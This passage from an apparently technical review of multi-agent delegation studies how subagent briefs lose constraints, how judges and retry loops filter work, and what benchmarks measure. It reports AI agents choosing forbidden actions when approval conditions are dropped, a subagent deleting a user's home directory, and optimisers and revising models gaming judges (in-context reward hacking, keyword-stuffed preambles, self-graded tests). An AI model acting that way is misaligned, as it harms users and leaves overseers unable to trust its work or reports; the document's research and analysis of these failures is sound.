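The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, including those with an intact blocker, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs with its thinking mode on and 43.1% with it off. GPT-5.4 mini never did, even though 22.7% of its handoffs had a deactivated blocker. In a smaller set of tests on other models, thinking mode raised the rate from zero to 17.6% for GPT-5.4 but lowered it from 50.0% to 36.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. More reasoning apparently doesn't reliably prevent forbidden actions when the handoff makes the condition seem less important.

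### Repairing the text or checking the action

The researchers next ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all with deactivated blockers, through two executor set-ups. They then repeated the runs after either repairing the handoff text or changing the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
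| All fields restored except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Executor told to check visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |

Restoring all four fields solved the problem completely in these tasks. The executor also had instructions to choose a safe fallback whenever it saw an explicit blocker, which makes the result less surprising, but the result does show that the executor could follow the rule once the text stated it properly. To restore the original condition, an actual system would also need to save an accurate copy before the first handoff, as Source does with its rules.

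The authorisation check worked nearly as well when the handoff was not repaired. Stricter instructions, a supplied permission record and an instruction to request human approval each reduced forbidden actions to zero. But the handoff text did not change, and 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker. An agent that later used one of them to plan further work would read that approval was a formality. A test that checked only the executor's final action would count the run as a success despite the flawed handoff.

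In a related test, researchers generated new handoffs under the same pressures and added one field at a time. Without additions, the executor chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only the prerequisite lowered the rate to 73.4%, only the authority's name to 21.9%, only a fallback to 10.9%, and only the stop status to zero. In the outage brief, "do not send the emails" would therefore probably work much better than "the manager's approval is outstanding". Adding "return the list and wait" would give the subagent a fallback.

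### The deleted home directory

In July 2026, a Codex subagent deleted most of the files in a user's home directory. *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database records the account of the user, AI investor Matt Shumer. He had given a cleanup task to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Ultra mode. A subagent assigned to review work used the wrong value for `$HOME`, the setting that stores the location of the user's personal files, and began deleting the whole folder. Shumer stopped the command before it finished.

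Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, later explained what the company had found in "a handful of reports" of deleted files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then deleted the user's real home directory by mistake. The deletions usually happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no automatic review and no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change).

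According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also said that this should not happen even with full access, and promised more safeguards and guidance towards safer permission settings. OpenAI had already warned in its published safety information that the model could take destructive actions instead of asking the user. System prompts that urged the model to be persistent made such actions more likely.

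Xu and colleagues present the deletion as a real example of authorisation getting lost in delegation, but the accounts from Shumer and Sottiaux do not support that reading very well. Neither mentions a limit that the main agent failed to pass on, and neither includes the subagent's brief. According to Sottiaux, the model was trying to work with a temporary folder and deleted the wrong one, which is an implementation error.

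A better brief might not have saved Shumer's files. Even if the brief had banned changes outside the project folder, a subagent that confused two locations could have broken the ban while trying to obey it. A sandbox that allowed changes only inside the project folder would have blocked the command despite the mistake.

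## Better briefs compared with shared context

A sandbox limits what a subagent can do but gives it no information about the task. An orchestrator can supply that information by writing a better brief or by sharing some of the material it used to write the brief. The table applies seven methods to the outage task.

| Method | What the subagent would get | Loss it mainly prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
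| List of requirements | "Leave out test accounts. Send nothing." | Missing or softened limits | Covers only what the orchestrator thought of |
| Statement of purpose | "The list is for apologies to everyone the outage affected." | Criteria that are too narrow | Can seem to permit a forbidden step |
| Form with required fields | A brief with an entry for "actions that need approval" | Forgotten kinds of information | The orchestrator can fill in a field badly |
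| User's original words | The manager's message, pasted below the brief | Changes of wording | Lacks facts the user never typed |
| Shared files | The incident report | Missing facts | Files go out of date |
| Copy of the whole context | Everything the orchestrator has read | Nearly all handoff losses | Fills the subagent's window |
| Resumed subagent | A follow-up message to the subagent that made the first list | Relearning the task | Old misunderstandings stay in its context |

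None of these methods closes an elicitation gap, because the missing answer isn't in the conversation, the files or any brief based on them.

### Purpose or requirements

The developers at exe.dev tell Claude to convey intent in its briefs because "goals are durable, orders are brittle". They argue that nobody can define a good set of rules in advance for messy real work, while current models have become good at using judgement as they go. A brief made up of orders also hides the reasons behind them, and each further layer of subagents loses more of those reasons.

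The outage task supports this argument. A subagent told to find failed logins leaves out the customer whose data export failed at ten o'clock. Given the list's purpose, which is to apologize to everyone the outage affected, the subagent has a reason to look for failed exports too, even though nobody mentioned them.

Requirements are also easier to check than a purpose. Anyone who knows which accounts are for testing can look for them in a table, but it is much harder to judge whether the table would help someone apologise well. A requirement also binds the subagent even when breaking it would help achieve the goal.

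Suppose the brief gave only a purpose: "The manager wants everyone affected by Tuesday's outage to get an apology." A subagent with an email tool could list the right customers, write a good apology and send it to all of them. That would serve the purpose but break the manager's ban on sending emails. The subagent couldn't have inferred the ban from the purpose, because the cautious manager and the impatient one from the earlier example share that purpose. If the brief instead gave only the ban and the failed-login criterion, no emails would go out, but the list would be wrong.

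The two work better together:

> The manager will use this list to draft apologies to everyone affected by Tuesday's outage between 09:10 and 11:40. List doubtful cases separately. Leave out test accounts. Do not send anything, even if sending looks like the obvious next step.

The three-line instruction file that exe.dev presents as a model of brevity has the same mixture. The first line is an absolute ban on `git push`, the command that uploads code changes to a shared repository. The other two require running a formatting tool after every edit and ask for prompts that convey intent. The author hopes to delete these two eventually, but doesn't say the same about the ban.

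Besides purposes and rules, a brief can supply facts. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes assuming that subagents in Claude Code would follow the "skills" active in the main session, which they don't unless the orchestrator passes them on. He considered making the orchestrator get his approval before starting any subagent, but instead had it name the relevant skills in each brief. When one missing fact would let a reasonably competent orchestrator decide correctly, he now writes down that fact instead of a procedure. This is one developer's rule of thumb, based on a few sessions with Claude Sonnet 5. In the outage example, it works well for the hours, since a subagent that knows them needs no instructions on filtering records, but less well for the ban, where the missing fact is itself a rule.

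Two theoretical proposals also combine purposes with limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a mandate that records an agent's purpose together with its scope, authority and duration. Authority can shrink as agents delegate further, but it can never grow. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. At the boundary the agent must ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter upwards or do nothing. When it is uncertain whether an action *a* meets all the conditions, the action falls inside the envelope only if

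Pr(*a* meets the conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R measures how serious the action is, and the threshold α never falls as R rises. Adding a doubtful customer to a draft list would therefore need little confidence, while emailing that customer would need a lot. But the formula doesn't include a way to estimate the probability, and a subagent that has never seen the ban may estimate it badly.

### Forms with required fields

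Like Anthropic's four-part brief, a form prompts the orchestrator to consider each kind of information, but a program can also reject a form with a blank field. *LCM* (2026) describes a system that does this when one subagent delegates to another. The subagent must state which work it is handing over and which it is keeping. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the system rejects the call and tells it to do the work itself. Each level of delegation therefore has a smaller task than the one above, so subagents can't pass the same job down forever.

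A similar check could reject the outage brief until the orchestrator filled in an "actions that need approval" field. That would probably have caught the missing ban, because the orchestrator still had the manager's message in its context and would have had a reason to look there. But a program can't easily check that the text in the field is right, so an orchestrator that wrote "none" would pass.

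### The user's words and shared files

exe.dev's own coding agent, Shelley, gives subagents access to a database of all the conversations, so they can consult the user's input as a primary source. In the outage task, a subagent that did so would see that the manager wrote "Leave out the test accounts" without any "where possible", and that nothing should go out yet.

The manager's message is only 27 words long, so pasting it into the brief would add little length, and the subagent would see it without having to look it up. The brief would still have to give the hours of the outage, which the message omits, and say which part of the job belongs to the subagent, since the message also mentions drafting apologies. In a long session, though, the user's instructions may be spread over dozens of messages, some of which cancel earlier ones. The developers at exe.dev do not report how much their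 database helps.

Files can supply facts that the user never typed. *Building an internal agent* describes a system in which the parent's call to a subagent contains both the prompt and a list of files the subagent may use. The incident report would be the obvious file to list here.

A shared file can also spread a mistake. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, agents coordinated through a "blueprint", a readable account of the mathematics that grew to 150 pages. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the main theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller class of cases. They built many later results on it, so removing it meant reorganising much of the work. Human supervisors reviewed the blueprint six times to catch problems like this. They also found places where the computer-checked statements were right but repeated edits had made the blueprint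 wrong, and added steps to keep the two consistent.

### Copying the whole context

A forked subagent starts with a copy of its parent's context. LangChain's toolkit for building agents offers this as an alternative to its default "isolated" mode, according to the company's *Subagents* guide. Codex also gives a fork a snapshot of the parent's history, and the fork then runs independently, according to *Capture the lifecycle* (2026). Claude Code now has fork mode on by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although subagents with their own definitions still start fresh.

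A fork given the outage task would have the manager's message and the incident report, so even a careless brief would do little harm. But a fork in Claude Code also inherits the parent's model and tools, so it would have the orchestrator's email tool, and the company couldn't save money by running it on a cheaper model. A fork also starts from a snapshot, so it would not automatically receive a correction the manager made five minutes later.

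The larger objection to sharing context is that subagents save context because they are isolated. *The rise and fall of Fable* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes an 80-minute run in which an orchestrator and its subagents built a falling-blocks game. The orchestrator used about 49,000 tokens, or 18% of its window. The 17 subagent runs used about 767,000 tokens in total, nearly three times the size of the orchestrator's window. Giving each run a copy of the orchestrator's final context would have added about 830,000 more, though early forks would have copied less.

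Forking gives up only part of the benefit, because a fork's searches and failed attempts still stay out of the orchestrator's context window. Garg considers this the main value of subagents. In his session, the orchestrator twice checked on its subagents by fetching a full transcript, which added tens of thousands of tokens of raw records that stayed in the main conversation for every later turn. An orchestrator that reads everything its subagents did loses the benefit even if each subagent started with a short brief.

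Copying also costs less than the full price of the copied tokens. When several requests begin with exactly the same text, a provider can process that text once, store the result and charge less for reusing it. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* starts every fork with the same system prompt, tools and conversation, and puts the new task at the end. Caching lowers the bill, but the copied text still takes up room in each fork's context window and competes for the model's attention.

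Privacy is another reason to share less. Tomasev and Yadav (2026) advise in *How agents can delegate better* that an orchestrator handling payroll should never share everything it has with a subagent. In the outage task, a fork that drafted the apologies would also have read whatever the manager and the assistant had said about who was to blame for the outage.

### Fresh, full and selected context compared

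Two experiments from 2026 compared these approaches. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions from GAIA, a test that involves web searches and reading files. Each subagent received an instruction, either alone, with the orchestrator's entire context, or with material the orchestrator had selected and compressed. The subagent's model, tools and system prompt stayed the same.

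The paper reports average scores of 86% for the instruction alone, 84% for full context and 96% for selected context. These don't match its scores by difficulty level, which work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Selected context scores highest either way, but a lead of four questions could be due to chance.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested what happens when a parent's context contains a conclusion the parent has since corrected. In one task, the child reads a list of purchases and has to name the category with the highest total. An early note gives groceries as the highest, which was true until more restaurant bills arrived. The child always has the complete list, so it can work out the answer itself.

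| Model | List only | List and correct note | List, correct note and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Average | 71.5% | 94.8% | 73.7% |

The full copy was barely better than a fresh start on average, while the selected note was far better than both. But the outdated notes lowered the scores of the two larger models by only two or three points. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the average is probably a poor guide to how a frontier model would perform.

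Thirty-two copies of one mistake is also an extreme test. With a single outdated copy, even the 1.7B model did 24 points better than with the list alone. When the parents wrote their own notes, the model did worse from the first copy onwards, although only half of its parents had reached the early conclusion and then corrected it. The selected note is also a best case, because the researchers chose it and knew it was right, while an orchestrator would have to work out which of its notes were still right.

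The version most useful for writing briefs gave the child the outdated notes without the correct one. Every model followed the outdated notes most of the time, and the 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, even though it also had the full list. The larger models had apparently been comparing the two notes rather than checking the list. A brief that passes on a wrong conclusion, such as "hit" meaning a failed login, puts a subagent in much the same position.

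Neither experiment included a forbidden action, so neither shows whether forks keep to a user's limits better than subagents with a written brief. A fork at least receives the limits in the user's words. The single agents in Xu and colleagues' benchmark also had the user's full request and almost never overstepped, which is encouraging but indirect evidence about forks.

### Resuming a subagent

A subagent that has finished one job can often take another. According to the vendor blog claudefa.st, the orchestrator in Claude Code can send it a message instead of writing a brief for a new subagent. If the manager looked at the list and also asked for customers with failed data exports, the original subagent's context would already include how the database was organised and which accounts were for testing.

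Shared context mostly saves repeated effort. Two of the four subagents in Garg's session worked on the same part of a program, and each had to learn its structure from scratch. He concluded that tasks needing the same background should not be split between subagents.

Resuming the subagent does not supply anything the first brief left out. Its context would still contain the failed-login criterion and no mention of the ban. The follow-up message should therefore state explicitly that the new definition replaces the old one. The table above suggests that a reasonably capable model can handle an outdated statement if it also has the current one.

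### The zone of indifference

In 1938 the American executive Chester Barnard described a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that an employee accepts without questioning them. The Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It argues that safety training and system instructions set the zone for current models, which comply with any request that doesn't clearly violate a rule. In a long chain of delegation, a small misunderstanding can then pass through many agents, because each one hands on the work without asking whether it still makes sense.

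The outage brief falls well inside the zone, since listing customers is harmless and nothing in the brief looks like a violation. Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent recognises when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to question. An agent that has only the brief may see nothing to question, but one that also has the manager's message can notice that the two differ on test accounts. Sharing the user's words and encouraging subagents to question their briefs therefore work better together than alone.

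They also borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give an underspecified request, and the junior one may be afraid to question it. They expect similar problems between agents, partly because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

The paper's main rule for dividing work, "contract-first decomposition", is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise to split it into smaller tasks until someone can. For the outage, this would replace "find customers hit by the outage" with separate searches for failed logins, failed exports and so on. Each search is easy to verify, but it is as hard as before to verify that together they cover everything the manager meant by "hit". The paper does not test the framework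 it proposes.

### How benchmarks measure delegation

*SwarmBench*, from August 2026, has 400 tasks of eight types, including downloading batches of files, tracing the cause of a system failure and filling in tables from web searches. The orchestrator gets only part of the task's context and can't use the tools or answer by itself. It has to create subagents and choose a model for each from a shared pool, so its score depends heavily on how it delegates.

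Of the ten orchestrators, GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. Qwen3-30B had the lowest, at 25.2. GPT-5.4 scored 88 on batch downloads but only 10 on tracing failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 working alone, but delegating was not the only difference, because its subagents could run on other models. A separate model also graded how well each orchestrator divided the work, assigned it and combined the results, and it gave the lowest grades for combining the results.

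*MS-Eval*, from October 2026, checks whether models delegate the right work at the right time. Its researchers wrote an ideal plan for each of 166 office and research tasks. In 89 of them the main agent should delegate, and in the other 77 it should do the work itself. The final score multiplies two numbers:

score = match with the ideal plan × average benefit over a single agent

The benefit averages success, speed and cost, and 50% means no difference from a single agent. A system that delegated perfectly but gained nothing from it would therefore score 50%, which makes the results look worse than they are. GLM-5.3 had the best score, 24.6%, with a match of 51.1% and an average benefit of 48.0%.

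| Model | Delegated when it shouldn't | Failed to delegate when it should | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 24.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 13.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 6.3% |

Across all 166 tasks, Kimi K3 was the only model for which the delegating set-up both raised the success rate, by 10.2 points, and lowered the cost, by $0.40 per task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised the cost by $4.20 per task and lowered the success rate.

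The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plans. It followed them closely and scored 39.1%, but on tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Even an ideal plan for when to delegate, and to whom, evidently doesn't guarantee a better result. On the delegated tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer sequential steps than a single agent but cost roughly 3.2 times as much.

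Neither benchmark scores the wording of the brief separately. *SwarmBench* includes it in broader grades, and *MS-Eval* matches each subagent to an ideal plan by the kind of work the subagent does. If that plan called for a database search, assigning the outage search to a suitable subagent would count as a match even if the brief left out the ban on sending.

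## What judges and retries can and cannot repair

Many systems check a subagent's work before using it. A judge, which can be a model or an ordinary program, accepts or rejects the output. After a rejection, the subagent tries again, often with the judge's comments in its context, until the judge accepts something or the attempts run out. In the outage task, this loop would quickly fix a table with no email addresses. It might never fix a table that omits the customers whose data exports failed, because the judge would need information about those customers to reject the table for omitting them.

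### What the judge knows

Some judges see only the brief. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), a system that builds teams of agents from a task description, a judge compares each agent's code with that agent's own specification, in up to three passes. In one example, the judge rejected code that returned raw text where the specification required structured fields. This is a good way to catch implementation errors, but it doesn't check for requirements that the specification left out.

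Other judges see the original request. *OneDayAgent* (2026) checks the final product against it, on the grounds that a system can finish every subtask and still lose an early constraint. The system then repairs only the faulty part. Ruan and colleagues included a similar check in an orchestrator prompt for command-line tasks. Before accepting a subagent's claim to be done, the orchestrator has to return to the task and check whether the subagent tested every requirement and edge case. If the orchestrator rejects the claim, the subagent's work is lost, because the next subagent starts in a fresh environment.

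A third kind of judge runs tests that the builder wrote, so it checks only what the builder thought to test. The last kind uses outside facts. For example, *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, compares the agent's changes to a database with those a reference solution makes. Separate judges check the agent's final message and whether the agent followed instructions. Only the instruction judge reads the record of the agent's steps.

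| What the judge knows | What it could catch in the outage task | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The brief | No email column, logins from Wednesday | Missing customers, emails sent too early |
| The manager's message | Test accounts left in, emails sent (if it sees the subagent's actions) | Customers left out by a narrow reading of "hit" |
| Tests by the orchestrator | Faults the orchestrator foresaw | Faults that follow from its own assumptions |
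| Server logs and the email outbox | Customers the query missed, emails sent | A reading of "hit" that the manager would reject |

A benchmark can supply a reference solution because someone has already done the task. A company with a new task usually has only partial outside evidence, such as the logs in the last row.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose an attempt is right, meaning it meets the user's intent, with probability q. The judge accepts a right attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability qt, wrong and accepted with probability (1−q)f, and otherwise rejected.

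Suppose that attempts are independent and the loop stops at the first acceptance. A rejection changes nothing about the next attempt, so the odds that an accepted output is wrong are the same on every round:

share of accepted outputs that miss the intent = (1−q)f / (qt + (1−q)f)

With q = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.3, this is 0.21 / 0.495, or 42%.

| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Nothing accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
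|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 21.0% | 50.5% | 42% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 31.6% | 25.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 41.0% | 3.3% | 42% |
| 10 | 57.5% | 42.4% | 0.1% | 42% |

Retries double the number of both right and wrong results here. The loop goes from finishing about half the time to nearly always, and someone who looks only at that rate could easily mistake the rise for an improvement in quality.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general version. If s is the overall chance that the judge accepts an attempt, the chance of delivering a right result within N attempts is (qt/s)(1 − (1−s)^N). As N grows, this rises towards qt/s but never exceeds it, so the limit in the example is 58%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already argued that false acceptances limit what repeated sampling can achieve, however much computing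 power is used.

Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong result does. In the example, if delivering nothing counts as zero, further attempts are worthwhile only when the harm from a wrong result is less than about 1.36 times the benefit of a right one. Retrying is therefore probably worthwhile for a draft list but not for an email to a thousand customers. When Stroebl and colleagues accounted for the harm from false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

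The formula also shows which improvements matter:

| Change to the example | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Judge accepts all good work (t = 1) | 41% |
| Judge accepts half as much bad work (f = 0.15) | 27% |
| Better brief doubles q to 0.6 | 17% |
| Judge accepts very little bad work (f = 0.02) | 5% |

Retries already make up for a judge that rejects too much good work, so raising t barely helps, but they can't make up for a judge that accepts bad work.

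### A judge that cannot see the requirement

If every failed attempt misses the same requirement, which the brief never mentions, a judge that has only the brief cannot tell these attempts from good ones. It therefore accepts both at the same rate. With f = t, the formula reduces to 1−q, so 70% of accepted outputs are wrong, the same share as with no judge.

In practice, some bad attempts usually break something the brief states, while others break only something it omits. If the split is even, with f = 0.3 for the first kind and f = 0.95 for the second, 61% of accepted outputs are wrong. A lower q raises that share. In AM-Bench, no run with missing constraints succeeded, so a judge without those constraints could have passed only failures, however many times it sent the work back.

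Retrying for reasons unrelated to quality, as the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* often did, costs tokens without filtering anything.

### How judges do in practice

Judges can do worse than the example's f of 0.3. Iyengar analysed eight model judges' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to the MATH-500 problems. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. With q still at 0.3, those rates would make 56% of accepted outputs wrong.

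*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic judges, cites a model judge on the same benchmark that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM was an exception, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. Despite rejecting so many right responses, it would suit a loop that allows many attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of being right (q = 0.3), about 7% of the outputs it accepted would be wrong, and it would need about five attempts on average to accept one. However, the wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, and an agent's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

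A strict judge needs retries. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found that adding a model judge to a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected correct repairs, and the system had no second attempt to replace them.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so taking a majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. There, using nine verdicts instead of one cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 attempts.

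Judges can also get worse when the worker gets better. HumanEval is a set of programming problems with fairly thin tests, to which HumanEval+ adds stricter ones. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs presumably look more like right ones. A company that upgrades its subagents should therefore measure f again.

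### Later attempts are less reliable

The formula treats all tasks as equally difficult, but hard tasks stay in the loop longer than easy ones, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake on them.

Suppose attempts succeed 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, which still averages 30%. With the same judge as before, 42% of the outputs accepted on a first attempt are wrong. If each task is retried until the judge accepts an output, 53% of the accepted outputs are wrong, and 86% are wrong on the harder half.

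In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in mathematical problem-solving. They grouped problems by how many attempts were needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts examine samples of the accepted answers.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% wrong | 35.0% wrong | 49.0% wrong |
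| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 11.8% wrong | 18.4% wrong | 24.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% wrong | 9.5% wrong | 12.6% wrong |

Some of the false positives that concern Rao and colleagues are "lucky guesses", where the final answer is right but the reasoning is broken. These would not matter to a user who wants only the answer. The trend is the important part, and both models show it too, although they found at most about half of the errors. An output that a judge accepts on the eighth attempt should probably be checked more closely than one accepted on the first.

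### When attempts learn from the judge

The attempts discussed so far have been independent, but in most agent loops the judge explains why it rejected the work and the subagent revises it. The judge's comments then become another source of information about the user's intent. If the judge has the manager's message and writes "the test accounts must come out", the subagent receives a requirement that the brief had stated less firmly.

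*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much specific feedback can help models revise their answers. It tested models on 1,000 difficult problems, mostly with free-form answers, each with a checklist of about ten items on average. When models revised without feedback, even the strongest gained little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest at 31.3%, improved by only 1.8 points over five turns. When told which checklist items they had missed, most of the large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

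The models could evidently fix their answers once they knew what was wrong. But the comments and the grade were both based on the same checklist, so a requirement missing from it could have gone unmet through all five turns without affecting either.

A revising subagent can also learn what the judge scores highly. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on "in-context reward hacking", in which a model's output drifts towards what scores well instead of what is good, without further training. One model revised each of 23 college application essays five times, while a second copy of the same model scored the essay and suggested changes. Human annotators rated the essays on the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

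With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. With GPT-4, the judge was still too generous, but the human scores trended upwards by the end. Both models are long out of date, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the effect.

The more lasting finding is that the gap opened when the author and the judge had access to the same number of earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when their histories differed. A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that read one essay at a time also stayed close to the human ratings. It therefore seems sensible to leave the final decision to a judge that did not take part in the revisions.

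Pan and colleagues summarise related work in which a different team, led by Alexander Pan, had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic. The judge measured what it was supposed to, but nobody had asked it to check for toxicity.

### Wrong feedback on right answers

A judge with a bad brief can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a subagent correctly includes the customers whose data exports failed. A judge that has only the outage brief would object that those customers had no failed logins, and the subagent would probably remove them.

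*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a training method for models that revise code over several turns, but it also tested this kind of pressure on programming problems. The researchers took 184 problems, each with a few visible tests, and swapped the expected outputs of two of those tests in each problem, making both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. The real score came from hidden tests, which were all correct.

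| Model | First attempt | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |

GPT-5 would break its program in response to a wrong test, then often repair it when the program next failed a correct one. Claude's errors tended to accumulate, although it had improved from turn to turn on the unaltered problems. A correct program fails only the wrong tests, so the feedback is most misleading when the model already has the right answer.

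For most of the models, the most common failure was what Chen and colleagues call semantic drifting, in which the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and started to solve a different one. The models rarely just inserted the expected wrong output. Semantic drifting is hard for a reviewer to spot because the code looks like a genuine solution.

Two wrong tests out of four visible ones are a severe handicap, and most real test suites should be better. But a judge that enforces a wrong criterion from a brief is wrong every time the criterion matters. Training can reduce the problem. When the researchers added examples of misleading feedback to the training of one 8-billion-parameter model, the number of revisions that conformed to a wrong test fell from 855 to 85, and the model's score rose over eight revisions instead of falling. The model did very slightly worse on a separate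 coding benchmark with accurate feedback, perhaps because it had become less responsive to feedback in general.

### Marking one's own work

An orchestrator that writes its own tests can make them too easy. In AppSci-Bench, where models build AI agents for a simulated business user, the builder can write an internal test set and keep revising its agent until the scores stop improving. Srivastava and colleagues found that 86 of 132 builds reached a near-perfect score on their own tests, after 2.5 rounds of testing on average. In 26 builds the first score was at least 0.99, which left almost no room to improve. The median test set had only 7.5 examples.

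The researchers examined 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8 more closely, comparing the model's own grades with scores on data it had never seen. Its own grades rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, while scores on the unseen data rose by 3.2. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so the model's tests were of some use. But in 6 of the 24 revision steps, Opus accepted a new version because its own grade had risen, even though the score on the unseen data had not changed.

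The starkest example comes from only one step of the invoice task, where the model's own grade rose by 54.9 points but the unseen score did not rise. A test set drawn from the builder's sample data can't check for kinds of fault missing from those data, so whatever the agent fails to elicit will be missing from its tests too.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared builds with and without this cycle of testing and revision, using Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in two harnesses each. Across 252 builds, the cycle made no detectable difference to any model's score. An orchestrator can delegate the review instead, but models may also write weak instructions for reviewers (see the next section).

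### A judge inside a prompt-writing loop

Some companies use a loop to improve the instructions themselves. One model rewrites an agent's prompt, a second judges the agent's output, and the system keeps whichever prompt scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such systems for contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

In one case the judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimising model changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The optimising model had not been given the judge's weighting and found the terms by keeping whatever scored well.

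Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 directories until its scores exactly matched those of human experts 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the same judge matched only 51.9% of the reference scores. A model calibrated against the experts had supplied 39 of those scores, so the second figure does not measure only agreement with humans. Even so, anyone who estimates f from the examples used to tune a judge is likely to get a value that makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

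Four successive revisions of the judge's scoring guide lowered agreement from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the guide unchanged, then raised agreement to 51.9%.

Wahi also admits that the retry loop in his improved system has the weakness described above. The optimiser retains the judge's objections across three attempts, so, as he notes, a change that passes on the third may simply be better targeted at the judge. Automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, which then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the test suite caught those six, and the system restored the earlier prompt.

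This is a field report from one team using one family of models, with small test sets and single runs. It shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

### Where outside checks make loops work

When the check is right, the same kind of loop can work well. On unaltered problems, one of the small models trained by Chen and colleagues scored 46.6% on its first attempt and 56.9% after eight revisions. The model received feedback only from the visible tests but was scored on the hidden ones, so the gain can't come from fitting the judge.

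Computer-checked proofs are close to the ideal case. If the checking program never accepts a wrong proof, f is zero and so is the share of wrong results. With q = 0.3 and t = 0.95, ten attempts would then succeed 96.5% of the time and otherwise deliver nothing. This is partly why the Fermat project could safely use a thousand agents. The guarantee covers only the statement being proved, however, so people still have to check that it is the right one.

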